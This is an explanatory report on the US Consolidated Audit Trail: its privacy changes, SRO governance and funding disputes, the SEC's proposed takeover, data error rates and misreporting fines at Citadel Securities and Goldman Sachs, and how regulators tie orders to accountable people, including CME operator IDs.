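Under its original plan, the CAT would have held customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and account numbers alongside their trades. The American Securities Association (ASA), which represents brokers and financial advisers, has led the opposition. Its president, Chris Iacovella, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*), meaning a store of data so valuable that it attracts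 thieves. Iacovella is worried about foreign governments as well as criminals, and about surveillance by the US government.

The SEC removed the personal data in stages:

- **March 2020:** it excused the SROs from collecting individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers.
- **February 2025:** it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of US individuals.
- **January 2026:** it made these exemptions permanent and let the SROs delete the customer data they had already collected. It also extended the change to foreign individuals and to companies.

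In January 2025, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, supported removing retail investors' personal information from the CAT, but said it had extensive security controls. The SEC also described the CAT's protections as stringent. They include encryption, multi-factor authentication, limits on what each user can see, and logs of what users do. Regulators may not use the data for commercial purposes.

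These controls are less effective against authorized users who misuse their access. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) describes an SEC employee who opened confidential enforcement files at home without permission and let her adult son look at them. He posted a screenshot on X. The ASA cites this as proof of the danger, but the files were in a different SEC system, so the incident does not show a flaw in the CAT's own defences. It better supports the general point that more users mean more risk, and the CAT must be able to serve at least 3,000 at once.

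The ASA wants changes beyond removing names. The CAT still gives each customer a code, the CAT Customer ID, which links their trading across brokers. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*, the ASA wants to abolish this code and use only the account identifiers that each firm assigns. It argues that brokers can quickly answer targeted questions about their customers.

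This would weaken surveillance. The trader in the earlier layering example sold his shares through one broker and placed his fake orders through another. Without a shared code, the two halves of the scheme would look like the work of unrelated customers. Brokers could identify him if a regulator asked, but the regulator would need a reason to ask. The ASA could reply that regulators should need one, since it regards tracking investors without evidence of wrongdoing as an unconstitutional search. A program that looks through everyone's orders for suspicious patterns does begin without evidence against anyone in particular. Better security cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what regulators do with their lawful access.

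For now, regulators using the CAT depend on the firms again when they need a name. The regulator uses the customer code to find the relevant accounts, then asks each broker who owns them. Blue sheets are awkward for this because they contain neither the customer code nor the account identifiers that brokers report to the CAT. SIFMA, a larger securities trade association, therefore wants to replace them, for stocks and listed options, with a secure central system for requesting identities. Such a system could keep regulators from collecting most customers' names. But each request would reveal to a broker which of its customers the regulator was examining, which could be a problem if the broker was involved in the misconduct.

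## Who governs and pays for a shared database

Deciding what the CAT collects and paying for it have mostly fallen to different parties. The SEC set the requirements, the SROs that run the CAT lent the money, and brokers now receive part of the bill. Nearly all of them, including the SROs, want to end the arrangement.

The SEC made the SROs act together because no single SRO has the legal authority to order every firm in the market to report. FINRA and the exchanges can each order only their own members to do so. Rule 613 therefore required all the SROs to agree on one plan and to write matching rules for their members. They formed a company, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC (CAT LLC), which hired FINRA's subsidiary to run the database. FINRA had objected to this design in August 2010, arguing that a joint plan would make it hard to keep changing the technical rules as markets changed.

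### One exchange, one vote

A committee of the SROs governs the CAT. FINRA explained the committee's voting rules in a June 2026 letter to the SEC. The plan has 28 participants with one vote each, and key decisions, including fees, important contracts and changes to the plan, need 19 votes. Four companies that each own several exchanges together hold 21 votes, and in practice each company's exchanges vote the same way.

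A proposal fails if ten participants oppose it, because the remaining 18 are too few to pass it. The four companies have 21 votes between them, so however those votes are divided, the two largest companies have at least 11 and can block a proposal together. If they had only ten, the two smaller companies could have at most five each, for a total of 20. The other seven participants, including FINRA, cannot block a proposal by themselves even if they all agree.

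A company gains votes by owning more exchanges, however little trading takes place on them. FINRA has one vote and oversees brokers' off-exchange trading, which is over 40 percent of US share volume. Brokers have no vote, but they sit on a 14-member advisory committee with investors and others. The SEC has no vote either, as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) points out, although it uses the data heavily and must approve any change to the plan.

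FINRA has an interest in criticizing rules that give it so little power. But two of the exchange companies, Nasdaq and Cboe, also told the SEC that Congress should fund the CAT, according to Legis1. They would presumably defend the present arrangement if they valued their votes more than the money.

### Why the costs grew

In 2016 the CAT's estimated operating cost was $55.8 million a year. The SROs budgeted over $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). By June 2026 they had cut the 2026 budget to roughly $147 million, according to FINRA.

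Growth in trading was large enough to explain the whole overrun. The CAT took in more than ten times as many events in 2024 as its planners had forecast, while the 2025 budget was about four and a half times the original estimate. That budget works out to about $1.60 per million 2024 events, compared with a forecast of $3.80. The lower unit cost does not prove that the SROs managed the system well, because computing and storage also became much cheaper after 2016.

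The CAT's budget for 2026 fell by about $100 million, even though the average number of stock trades per day rose by more than 38 percent in 2025. The budget seems to have fallen mainly because the SEC let the SROs do less with the data. Besides the relief already mentioned on linking, late reports and personal details, the SEC approved amendments in March 2026 that, according to FINRA, cover the processing, availability and retention of data.

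The SROs considered going further, but they dropped a change to the timetable for linking orders because it would have raised costs outside the CAT. They also decided to keep the CAT Customer ID.

The SROs could not have made most of these cuts by themselves, because the expensive features came from Rule 613, the plan that the SEC had approved, and the SEC's interpretations of both. The SROs had to pay for these requirements, but only the SEC, which did not have to pay, could relax them. To adopt a cheaper design, the SROs had to agree on it among themselves and then persuade the SEC. This probably helps explain why savings of this size arrived about nine years after the SEC approved the plan.

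### The fight over fees

For years the SROs paid for the CAT themselves. They lent CAT LLC $915 million, expecting brokers to cover part of the cost eventually. The SROs first proposed a funding model eleven years ago and still have no permanent one.

In September 2023 the SEC approved the Executed Share Model, which charged for each share traded. It divided the cost of a trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange where it took place. For trades made off an exchange, FINRA paid the exchange's third. Each options contract counted as the number of shares it covered, usually 100. CAT LLC began charging brokers for current costs with trades in September 2024, and for some past costs a month later.

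The ASA and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the model in court. In July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the SEC's approval as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for agency decisions that lack adequate reasons. The court found that the SEC had not properly considered that the SROs could pass their own third of the costs on to their members, so brokers could have ended up paying everything. It also faulted the SEC for relying on its economic analysis from 2016, when the agency expected the CAT to be far cheaper.

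FINRA gets most of its income from fees on its member brokers, so brokers will end up paying most of whatever share of the bill a funding model assigns to FINRA. An exchange company has shareholders and other sources of income, so it could absorb its share rather than pass it on, if required to.

CAT LLC stopped collecting fees for a time after the ruling. In September 2025 it filed a revised version of the model. The SEC modified that version and approved it on 16 March 2026 for two years (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System*, 2026). The new model already faces a court challenge. Charges resumed with trades made in May 2026. The rate for current costs is $0.000001 per share, according to an options exchange's notice in the Federal Register (2026). At that rate, Broker B, which bought 400 shares in the earlier example, would owe four hundredths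 of a cent.

CAT LLC is also trying to recover past costs. FINRA (2026) has proposed a separate fee on its members for certain costs from before 2022 that earlier invoices did not cover. The SROs have so far recovered only a fraction of what they believe the industry owes them.

These sums are small compared with the value of the trading that the CAT tracks. FINRA puts the average value of US stock trades in 2025 at $828.1 billion a day, or about $207 trillion over 250 trading days. Spread over stock trades alone, the CAT's entire 2025 budget comes to about $1.20 for every $1 million traded. The largest brokers still have good reason to fight over the fee because they handle so much trading, and they also have to pay for their own reporting systems. But brokers' lack of a vote on the budget has probably prolonged the dispute as much as the amount they are charged.

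### The SEC's proposal

On 20 November 2026, in Release 34-106950, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and adopt a new Rule 17a-26. The SROs would no longer have to maintain a joint system, and the direct reporting described earlier would take its place. The SEC would own, operate and pay for the CAT, using money from Congress. The agency will accept comments until 25 January 2027 and has given no date for a final rule.

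The database's operator might not change. Legis1 reports that SIFMA suggested keeping FINRA's subsidiary in that role. FINRA wants the SEC to reuse the existing reporting formats because firms have already spent heavily on them.

SIFMA supports the SEC's proposal to restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). It had campaigned for a similar change, and SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the current structure for "insular decision making" and cost overruns. FINRA mainly argues that the change would give the SEC more reason to consider whether an expensive new feature was worth the price, because the SEC would have to ask Congress for the money. FINRA also expects the change to eliminate CAT LLC's costs and some of the spending on consultants.

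Randall reports that the proposal would cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. That figure probably refers mostly to cuts the SROs have already made, because the budget had fallen by about that much, and saving the same amount again from a budget of $147 million would be very hard.

If Congress funded the CAT, most of the money would come from fees on securities sales rather than from taxpayers. Under Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC collects these fees from the SROs and adjusts the rate so that the total roughly equals its regular appropriation. A larger appropriation for the CAT would therefore raise the rate. FINRA passes its Section 31 fees on to its members, who may pass them on to customers.

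The change would still redistribute the cost among traders. The current CAT fee depends on the number of shares traded, while the Section 31 fee depends on their dollar value. A sale of 1,000 shares incurs the same CAT fee at $5 a share as at $500, but the Section 31 fee would be 100 times as large at the higher price. The exchange companies would probably benefit, because they could stop lending money to CAT LLC and leave the SEC to justify the budget.

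### Depending on Congress and the SEC

FINRA argues that federal funding would be more stable than the present fees, which is plausible after one failed funding model and a two-year replacement. But Congress sets the SEC's budget annually and can cut it or attach conditions. Legislators who regard the CAT as government surveillance could try to cut its funding without repealing the rule. Brokers would presumably still have to report, while regulators would lose some of their ability to process the reports.

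The SEC also needs enough staff and expertise to manage the system. In August 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the SEC would evaluate whether it had adequate resources to take over (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The SEC's record with Rule 613 gives some reason for doubt, because it approved many of the requirements that it later relaxed to save money. Having to pay for the system may make the SEC more careful, but nobody has tested this yet.

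The surveillance objection is harder to assess. The ASA complained about surveillance but welcomed a proposal to give the database to the government. The SEC can already search the CAT, so the transfer alone would not let its staff see anything new, but it would change who decides whether to share the data with others. Other government agencies and private litigants can currently send requests to any SRO, and the SROs usually try to coordinate their replies with the SEC. FINRA wants the SEC to own all past and future CAT data and handle these requests itself. A single owner could refuse improper requests more consistently, but it could also agree to share everything, and no SRO would be in a position to object.

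### Building the database and using it

The SROs' poor record in jointly building the CAT is weaker evidence against self-regulators building audit trails in general. FINRA could run OATS, a much smaller system built under an SEC order, without the consent of rival exchange companies. The CAT's particular difficulty was that a committee of competitors had to carry out someone else's design and then divide the cost. An industry with several self-regulatory bodies would face a similar problem in building a shared database, unless someone had the authority to settle their disputes.

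FINRA has a better case on how well the SROs use the data. It uses the CAT to choose which parts of a firm to examine as well as to search for manipulation, and says that this lets it send firms fewer requests. It also reports cases in which the customer code revealed one person trading through accounts at different brokers, with nothing else in the audit trail to connect them. In other cases, trading that looked suspicious in one account made sense once the code let FINRA see the customer's other accounts, so it closed the matter without contacting the brokers.

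FINRA does not give the number of cases of either kind, and it has an obvious interest in keeping its access. Still, its examples depend on comparing records from several firms, which no broker could do alone. Such comparisons would be just as useful if the SEC owned the database.

FINRA could lose that access if the new rule were poorly drafted. It would still have a legal duty to police its members, including their trading away from the exchanges, but would need the SEC's permission to see the records. FINRA therefore wants the SEC to state the terms of access clearly and avoid any interruption during the transfer. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for all SROs to have equal access. FINRA has also spent its own money connecting CAT data to its surveillance systems, a cost outside the CAT's budget. If the SEC changed how SROs receive the data, FINRA would have to rebuild some of those connections,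 presumably using its members' fees.

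## How accurate self-reported data is and what misreporting costs

FINRA compares brokers using data that the brokers report about themselves. The CAT's published error rates are very low, but they count only the errors that software can recognize, so they can stay low even when a firm misreports on a large scale. FINRA has fined two of the largest trading firms in the US for misreporting tens of billions of events each.

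### How the CAT catches errors

The CAT's software first checks each report individually. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2020), an order approving FINRA's plan to retire OATS, lists the tests. In the earlier example, where a customer asked Broker A to buy 1,000 shares of XYZ, the software should reject Broker A's report if it gives the price as "twenty", leaves out the symbol, lists a negative number of shares or names an exchange that does not exist. It should also catch fields that contradict each other, such as a limit order without a limit price. Broker A then has to correct and resend the report.

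The software then tries to link the report to others and checks for missing links within each firm, between firms, and between brokers and exchanges. For off-exchange trades, it also checks for the separate trade report that brokers must send to a FINRA facility.

Some of these checks are possible because both the sending and the receiving firm report an order, although a missing match does not show which firm made the mistake. On 4 February 2026, firms sent in 3.95 billion of about 106 billion stock reports late, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026). At first, 6.4 percent of the orders that brokers reported receiving from other brokers had no match. After corrections, this fell to 0.004 percent, probably because the late reports supplied the missing matches. One firm's late reports can therefore make another firm's accurate reports look faulty for a few days.

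However, the other firm can contradict a report only on facts it knows. Broker B knows that an order came from Broker A, but not which customer placed it or whether that customer later asked to cancel. The matching key also leaves out price and quantity, so two reports can link even if they list different prices. A regulator would need a further search to find the discrepancy.

Firms must submit corrections by the third day, and the data is ready for regulators on the morning of the fifth trading day. Firms also get monthly report cards that compare their error rates with those of their peers and the whole industry. If a firm finds a mistake that the software missed, FINRA still expects it to submit corrections, and the firm can use a form to report itself.

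### Error rates and the retirement of OATS

The CAT plan set an initial maximum error rate of 5 percent for the data firms submitted, before any corrections. The SROs chose this figure after considering OATS error rates, the number of new requirements, and how many firms had never reported to an audit trail. Under the plan, errors are expected to become "de minimis", or negligible, after correction.

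FINRA wanted a more detailed test before it retired OATS. It divided errors into five categories and required the error rate in each to average no more than 5 percent before correction and 2 percent after, over at least 180 days. It measured these rates from 26 October 2020 to 26 April 2021, for stocks only, because OATS did not cover options. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2021) contains the results, shown here as error rates. The last two rows belong to a single category.

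| Type of error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected reports | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Missing links within a firm | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Missing links between brokers | 0.92% | 0.16% |
| Missing order links of all kinds | 0.34% | 0.07% |
| Orders sent to exchanges without a match | 0.49% | 0.13% |
| Off-exchange trades without a matching trade report | 0.66% | 0.47% |

Firms passed easily. The overall error rate after correction was 1.01 percent, about the same as in OATS.

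FINRA expected some mistakes to appear only when it ran its own searches, so it did not rely on error rates alone. Firms were reporting the same orders to both systems at the time, so FINRA could compare the number and mix of events in each, including the number of sales that firms had marked as short. It concluded that the CAT data was, "in the aggregate", a sufficient replacement.

Error rates have since fallen further. In July 2026 the rate was 0.0904 percent for stocks and 0.0528 percent for options, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026). These rates are the number of errors divided by the number of records processed. For June, the plan had reported 0.1789 percent for stocks and 0.2010 percent for options. At the volumes of early 2026, the July rate for stocks would still mean nearly 70 million errors a day.

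The averages also hide some very bad days. On 1 October 2025, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2025), 17.3 percent of options records initially had errors. Corrections fixed nearly all the missing links but left an error rate of 4.5 percent, because lateness can't be corrected. On 5 February 2026, about 94 percent of the stock records in the trade-matching category initially failed, and 80 percent still failed after correction. The overall error rate that day was only 0.64 percent, because trades are a tiny share of all events. That overall figure would have badly misled a regulator investigating a trade from that day.

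### False values that pass every check

A short sale is a sale of shares that the seller has borrowed or does not yet own. Brokers must mark each sale as long or short, partly because the rules restrict short selling in a stock whose price has fallen sharply. Software can easily find a blank in this field. But if a broker marks a short sale as long, checks on the form of the data will not detect the error, because "long" is a permitted value and the report still links correctly.

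From 2015 to 2018, Goldman Sachs marked 60 million short sale orders as long, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Fined for Marking 60 Million Short Sales as Long*. The firm's software lacked a line of code needed to mark them correctly, and InvestmentNews reports that Goldman fixed it only after FINRA pointed out the problem. The mistake also affected trading, because 12,335 of the orders were executed while restrictions on short selling were in force. FINRA fined the firm $3 million.

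Another Goldman case, about blue sheets, involved both kinds of error. The SEC's order, as quoted in the National Law Review, found about 100 million transactions with the transaction type left blank. A check for empty fields could have caught those. The order also found about 2.4 million transactions with times in Central instead of Eastern Time. A trade at 11:00 in New York then appears to have happened at 10:00, when the market was also open, so the wrong time looks normal.

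If a firm reports the wrong time for a trade, a regulator might catch the error by comparing the firm's report with the exchange's. The errors that are hardest to catch are in fields that only one firm fills in, such as the type of account or the capacity in which the firm traded.

### How three large failures arose

Citadel Securities misreported about 42.2 billion stock and options events between June 2020, when it began reporting to the CAT, and July 2022. FX News Group's *Citadel Securities to pay $1M fine for alleged FINRA rule violations* describes 33 types of error, of which three accounted for 41.8 billion events:

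- For 31.2 billion cancellations, the firm failed to enter zero as the number of shares still open. This lasted until the end of 2020.
- For 6.3 billion new orders, it used the code "representative eligible" instead of "representative", which marks an order that a firm places in its own account to fill a customer's order. This lasted until April 2021.
- For 4.3 billion orders, it left out the code for "immediate or cancel", an instruction to fill the order at once or withdraw it. This lasted until February 2022.

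These mistakes could affect a search for spoofing. An immediate-or-cancel buy order is canceled within moments if no one fills it, as the trader intended. Without the code, the trader could appear to have placed an ordinary order and then withdrawn it.

The errors also overlapped with FINRA's 180-day test of the CAT, so FINRA judged the CAT accurate enough while one of its biggest reporters was getting billions of fields wrong. The software must have accepted most of the faulty cancellations, which alone come to about 230 million per trading day. If it had been rejecting them, and they were spread fairly evenly, the industry would have had to submit more than 750 billion stock reports a day to keep the rejection rate at 0.03 percent. The whole CAT, including options and the exchanges' own reports, averaged about 611 billion a day in 2024.

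ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (2024) quotes FINRA as attributing the errors to coding and system problems, faulty data from third parties, and Citadel Securities' own interpretation of how to report certain situations. The firm found many of the errors in its own reviews. It had fixed all 33 by September 2022, but correcting the old reports took one to 17 months after each fix. It also sent about 580 million reports late, and later found four more problems affecting some 3.2 billion events, which it finished correcting in August 2024. FINRA publicly censured the firm and fined it $1 million that October.

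Goldman Sachs misreported 36.6 billion stock order events between June 2020 and June 2023. AltsWire's *Goldman Sachs Fined $1.45 Million for Billions of Misreported Trades* attributes this to coding mistakes that put wrong values in fields such as the flag for whether a customer's order could be displayed to the market. Until March 2022, almost two years after reporting began, Goldman had no process for comparing the data the CAT had accepted with its own order and trade records.

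A separate fault at Goldman lasted only from October to November 2021. After the firm reconfigured an order gateway, its system labeled some trades as agency trades, made on a customer's behalf, when Goldman had traded as principal, for its own account. Stempel (2025), in *Goldman Sachs fined for failing to properly report billions of trades*, reports 90.8 million inaccurate order memoranda, 6.9 million misreported trades and more than 372,000 faulty customer confirmations. The $1.45 million fine in May 2025 covered both failures, and Goldman settled without admitting or denying them.

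OATS data had similar problems. In 2015 FINRA fined another part of the bank, Goldman Sachs Execution & Clearing, $1.8 million. The firm, which ran an alternative trading system, had failed to report a substantial number of its order events for about seven years. It had also sent inaccurate data about other events for more than eight years, and for ten months it left milliseconds out of its time stamps, although its own system had recorded them. In its announcement, FINRA blamed inadequate systems and controls but did not describe the underlying faults or give a total number of events.

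The missing events are a different problem from Citadel Securities' wrong codes, because checking the contents of reports cannot reveal a report that nobody filed. To find a missing event, a regulator needs some other trace of it, such as a report from the firm that sent the order.

### What a misreported event costs

The Citadel Securities fine comes to $24 per million misreported events. Some other firms paid much more per error. Bloomberg's *Goldman, Citadel Securities Pay SEC Millions Over Trade Labeling* reports that the SEC fined Goldman $6 million for the blue sheet errors, which affected at least 163 million transactions. In May 2026, the trading firm Liquidnet agreed to pay $250,000 for wrongly including about 67 million orders in its public reports on how well it executed trades, according to FINRA (2026).

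| Case | Faulty records | Fine | Fine per million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities, CAT | 42.2 billion | $1 million | $24 |
| Goldman Sachs, CAT and other failures | 36.6 billion | $1.45 million | $40 |
| Liquidnet, public reports | 67 million | $250,000 | $3,700 |
| Goldman Sachs, blue sheets (SEC) | 163 million | $6 million | $37,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, short sales | 60 million | $3 million | $50,000 |

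The fine per record varies by a factor of about 2,000, while the total fine varies by a factor of 24. Regulators evidently do not set fines by counting records, and for good reason. At the per-record rate in the blue sheet case, Citadel Securities would have owed about $1.6 billion, mostly for three mistakes. One wrong line of code produces billions of faulty events at a large market maker and perhaps a few thousand at a small broker, though both firms may have been equally careless.

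Fines are probably better compared by the number of distinct faults than by the number of records. Citadel Securities paid about $30,000 for each of its 33 error types, though this figure is slightly too high because the fine also covered the later problems. The SEC's order against Goldman covered 43 types, according to BrokeAndBroker's *Wall Street Regulators Provide Express Check-Out Line for Goldman Sachs*, which works out to about $140,000 each. The SEC was therefore about five times as severe per error type, compared with roughly 1,500 times per record.

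The CAT's cloud computing fees were $135 million in 2024, or 88 cents per million events, according to SEC figures. Citadel Securities was fined about 27 times that rate for the events it misreported. But a firm deciding how much to spend on accuracy cares about the total fine, and $1 million is not much for a firm of this size. According to Corso (2026), in *Citadel Securities Lobbies SEC For $119M CAT Fee Refund*, the firm has been pressing the SEC to return $119 million in CAT fees, though some of that money may have come from other firms.

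Reporting fines are generally modest. FINRA brought 35 trade reporting cases in 2025, with fines totaling about $5.9 million, according to a law firm's analysis reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). That averages less than $170,000 per case and is about 8 percent of the $75 million in fines FINRA imposed that year. Goldman's fine made up about a quarter of the trade reporting total.

Whether such fines deter anyone depends on how likely a firm is to be caught:

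expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

Suppose a firm could prevent its reporting errors by paying two specialists a total of $500,000 a year to check its reports. Over two years, they would cost $1 million. If the fine for the errors is also $1 million and the regulator has a 50 percent chance of discovering them, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the firm saves $500,000 on average by not hiring the specialists. The fine would have to be more than $2 million to give the firm a financial reason to check. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of detection because undiscovered errors don't appear in any statistics.

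The calculation leaves out several other costs to firms. Citadel Securities had to correct billions of old reports as well as pay the fine. A censure goes on a firm's public record, where customers and other regulators can see it. Serious errors can also disrupt a firm's own business, as when Goldman sent customers wrong confirmations. If these costs came to another $1 million in the example, and the firm bore them only when caught, the expected loss would equal the cost of the specialists.

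The published accounts of these cases describe coding faults, bad data and misunderstandings, not attempts to hide misconduct. Firms can also argue that a fine is a poor remedy for such accidents, since nobody chooses to make them. That is fair for the original mistake, but a fine can influence how many people a firm hires to look for mistakes and how quickly it repairs them.

Fines for misreporting can also discourage firms from looking for errors. In the blue sheet case, Goldman reviewed its whole reporting program and reported 29 of the 43 error types to the regulators itself. A firm that does this makes its own punishment more likely. Suppose that a review costs $200,000, that an unreported error would bring a fine of $1 million, and that the chance of discovery is 30 percent. Without a review, the firm's expected fine is $300,000, so the review saves money only if the fine for a self-reported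 error is below $100,000. If the regulator adds another $1 million to the fine for failing to look, the expected fine without a review rises to $600,000, and that threshold rises to $400,000.

### Why firms must supervise their own reporting

FINRA's rules require firms to have written procedures designed to make their reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) timely, complete and accurate, even when an outside company does the reporting. FINRA expects firms to compare what they sent to the CAT with their own order and trade records, and recommends that they check the CAT's feedback every day, however low their error rate.

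Goldman paid a larger fine than Citadel Securities for fewer misreported events. Its settlement included violations of the supervision rule, while the accounts of the Citadel Securities case list only violations of reporting rules and of a general rule on standards of conduct. Goldman's lack of a comparison process may partly explain the larger fine, but the fine also covered the faulty confirmations and memoranda, so it is unknown how much of it was for the supervisory failure.

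The duty to review helps the regulator because a missing review is much easier to prove than a false value. FINRA needs to know the right codes to find the wrong ones in 36.6 billion events, but it can ask Goldman for its procedures and results to establish that the firm had no comparison process before March 2022. Even if a firm produces records of a review that nobody properly carried out, FINRA can still test the CAT reports.

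These reviews depend on samples, because no firm can compare billions of events by hand. A random sample of 300 events has about a 5 percent chance of missing a fault that affects 1 percent of a firm's events. The chance rises to 99.7 percent if the fault affects only one event in 100,000, perhaps because it is limited to a rare type of order. FINRA therefore criticizes firms whose samples are too small or lack variety, and expects samples to cover all of a firm's desks, business lines and types of order.

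The CAT's size gives a regulator little protection against such faults. Random typing errors might roughly cancel out over billions of events, but a faulty program repeats the same mistake every time, so collecting more reports from it doesn't make the data more accurate. A regulator can infer from a low error rate that most reports arrived on time, in the right form, and with matching keys. It can be fairly confident about facts that two firms reported separately. For a field that only one firm fills in, it has little more than the firm's word until somebody checks a sample against another source.

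The other source also has to be independent. Goldman's gateway fault corrupted its order memoranda as well as its trade reports, so comparing the two might have shown that they agreed. A reviewer would have had to check other evidence, such as whether the shares came from Goldman's own account or a customer's.

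## Tying recorded actions to accountable people

An order report can be accurate in every field and still identify only an account. To question someone or bar them from the industry, FINRA has to find the person behind the account. In the stock market, finding that person takes several codes and at least one request to a broker. Futures exchanges collect more information at the start by requiring every order message to contain a code for whoever is operating the trading system.

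### Firms, accounts and customers

Every brokerage firm has a number in FINRA's industry registry, the Central Registration Depository (CRD). Liquidnet, for example, appears in FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions July 2026* (2026) as CRD #103987. Registered representatives, the employees licensed to deal with customers, also have CRD numbers. They keep them when they change jobs, so a broker cannot lose a disciplinary record by moving to another firm. Customers do not have CRD numbers.

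Brokers report a firm-designated ID for customers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026) defines it as a unique and persistent identifier for a trading account. The ID cannot be the real account number unless the firm is trading for itself. Each broker assigns its own IDs, so a customer with accounts at three brokers has at least three unrelated IDs.

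The CAT Customer ID joins them. As the SEC explained in a January 2026 order, the CAT creates this code without receiving the customer's name or Social Security number:

1. The broker puts the customer's Social Security or taxpayer number through a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input but is hard to run backwards.
2. The broker sends the output, called a transformed identifier, to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from the account details.
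3. The isolated system converts the transformed identifier into the CAT Customer ID, which the broker never sees.
4. The CAT links the customer ID to the firm-designated IDs, and so to the customer's orders.

Two brokers with the same customer will produce the same transformed identifier, so both accounts get the same customer ID. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may give different brokers different government IDs and so receive several customer IDs.

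A hash is hard to reverse only if there are too many possible inputs to try. There are just one billion possible Social Security numbers, and the Financial Information Forum warned that a thief with the stored identifiers could hash every number and look for matches. An ordinary graphics card could do this in seconds. The SROs replied that the CAT needs the identifiers to check whether a customer already has a code, and that very few staff can get even temporary access to the isolated database. The SEC accepted this, but the identifiers are still just as easy to reverse, so customers' privacy depends on keeping intruders out.

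The SROs say regulators can still identify a company by its legal entity identifier, a public code used worldwide. But only 37,627 of the roughly 4.2 million US legal entities in the CAT, less than 1 percent, had one.

The SEC also assigns IDs to large traders, who trade at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. Brokers have to watch for customers who should have registered, but each broker sees only the trading it handles. Someone who buys 1.5 million shares through each of two brokers in a day passes the daily threshold without either broker noticing. The CAT Customer ID would reveal the total. But in early 2026 the SEC let the SROs remove large-trader IDs from the CAT, and it is now asking whether it could still use the database to find unregistered large traders.

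### From a code to a name

Suppose the layering trader from earlier sold the 500 shares through Broker C, under firm-designated ID K204, and placed the fake buy orders through account M58 at Broker D. The CAT links both K204 and M58 to customer 7731. The investigator now knows that one customer did both things, but not who the customer is.

Neither broker can look up customer 7731, because brokers do not have the CAT's customer codes. The investigator has to send each broker a manual request that quotes K204 and M58 and asks who owns the account. Suppose both name Alder Trading LLC, which has six traders. The CAT no longer collects lists of authorized traders, so the investigator must then ask Alder which of the six was at work that morning. Alder is a customer, not a FINRA member, so FINRA cannot compel it to answer and may have to refer the matter to the SEC.

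Going from a person to a customer ID is much faster. A regulator who has the person's Social Security number can enter it in the CAT's search tool and get the ID. SIFMA's members worry that a regulator who has connected a person to a customer ID can then follow that person's trading indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The SEC answers that the CAT's rules on access and logging are designed to prevent such misuse.

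### The person operating the system

CME Group runs four US futures exchanges that write and enforce rules for their own markets, under the oversight of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Under CME's Rule 576, everyone who enters orders on Globex, its electronic trading platform, must have a unique operator ID and may not use anyone else's. The ID goes into every message except technical ones such as logons, and other traders cannot see it. MIAX, another futures exchange, has a similar rule.

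The operator ID is also a code, but it leads to a name more quickly. CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) requires members, their employees and some others to register their IDs with the exchange. For everyone else, the clearing member, which guarantees the customer's trades, must identify the person to the exchange "immediately upon request". This applies even to an omnibus account, in which another broker pools its customers' trades and the clearing member may not know the customers. Clearing members must also keep records on each ID's holder for at least five years, but the records need not include names for omnibus accounts whose customers they do not know.

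When a program generates the orders, the operator ID must belong to the person monitoring the program at that moment, even if someone else started it. If several people run a program together, they can share a team ID, but a new shift needs a new one. An executive cannot be listed as head trader on every shift just because they are financially responsible for the program. Anyone who claims to have monitored a program for longer than a normal shift must be able to show how they did so. CME therefore uses the operator ID to identify who was supervising the program, information that the CAT does not record.

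Rule 536, as described in CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), requires clearing members to keep an audit trail of every message to and from Globex, or have someone keep it for them, for at least five years. Timestamps must be accurate to the millisecond or better, and the person entering the order must not be able to change them.

Each order also needs a flag that marks it as manual or automated. An order is manual if an individual enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes straight to the exchange. If a trader types in an order for 1,000 contracts and a program sends it out in small pieces, the order is automated. The flag describes only how an order reached the exchange, so a trader who types in whatever a computer model recommends is still entering manual orders.

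### Shared and borrowed IDs

These rules work only if people use their own IDs. In a case summarized by the National Law Review, a trader spoofed the crude oil futures market in late 2016 and placed his smaller, real orders under another person's ID. A search that grouped orders by operator would have attributed the spoof orders and the real orders to different people. The National Law Review also reports that an employer let a trader use a colleague's ID while he deliberately traded the employer's accounts against each other. In a more recent settlement reported by Hedgeweek, two traders were accused of exploiting a quirk in how the exchange allocated futures, and one had used the other's ID.

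Exchanges can also punish supervisors for lending their IDs. According to FX News Group's *Trader to pay $100k fine for violations of CME rules*, CME alleged that a trader had let an employee enter stock-index futures orders under the trader's ID for about eleven weeks in 2021. The charges included failing to supervise the employee.

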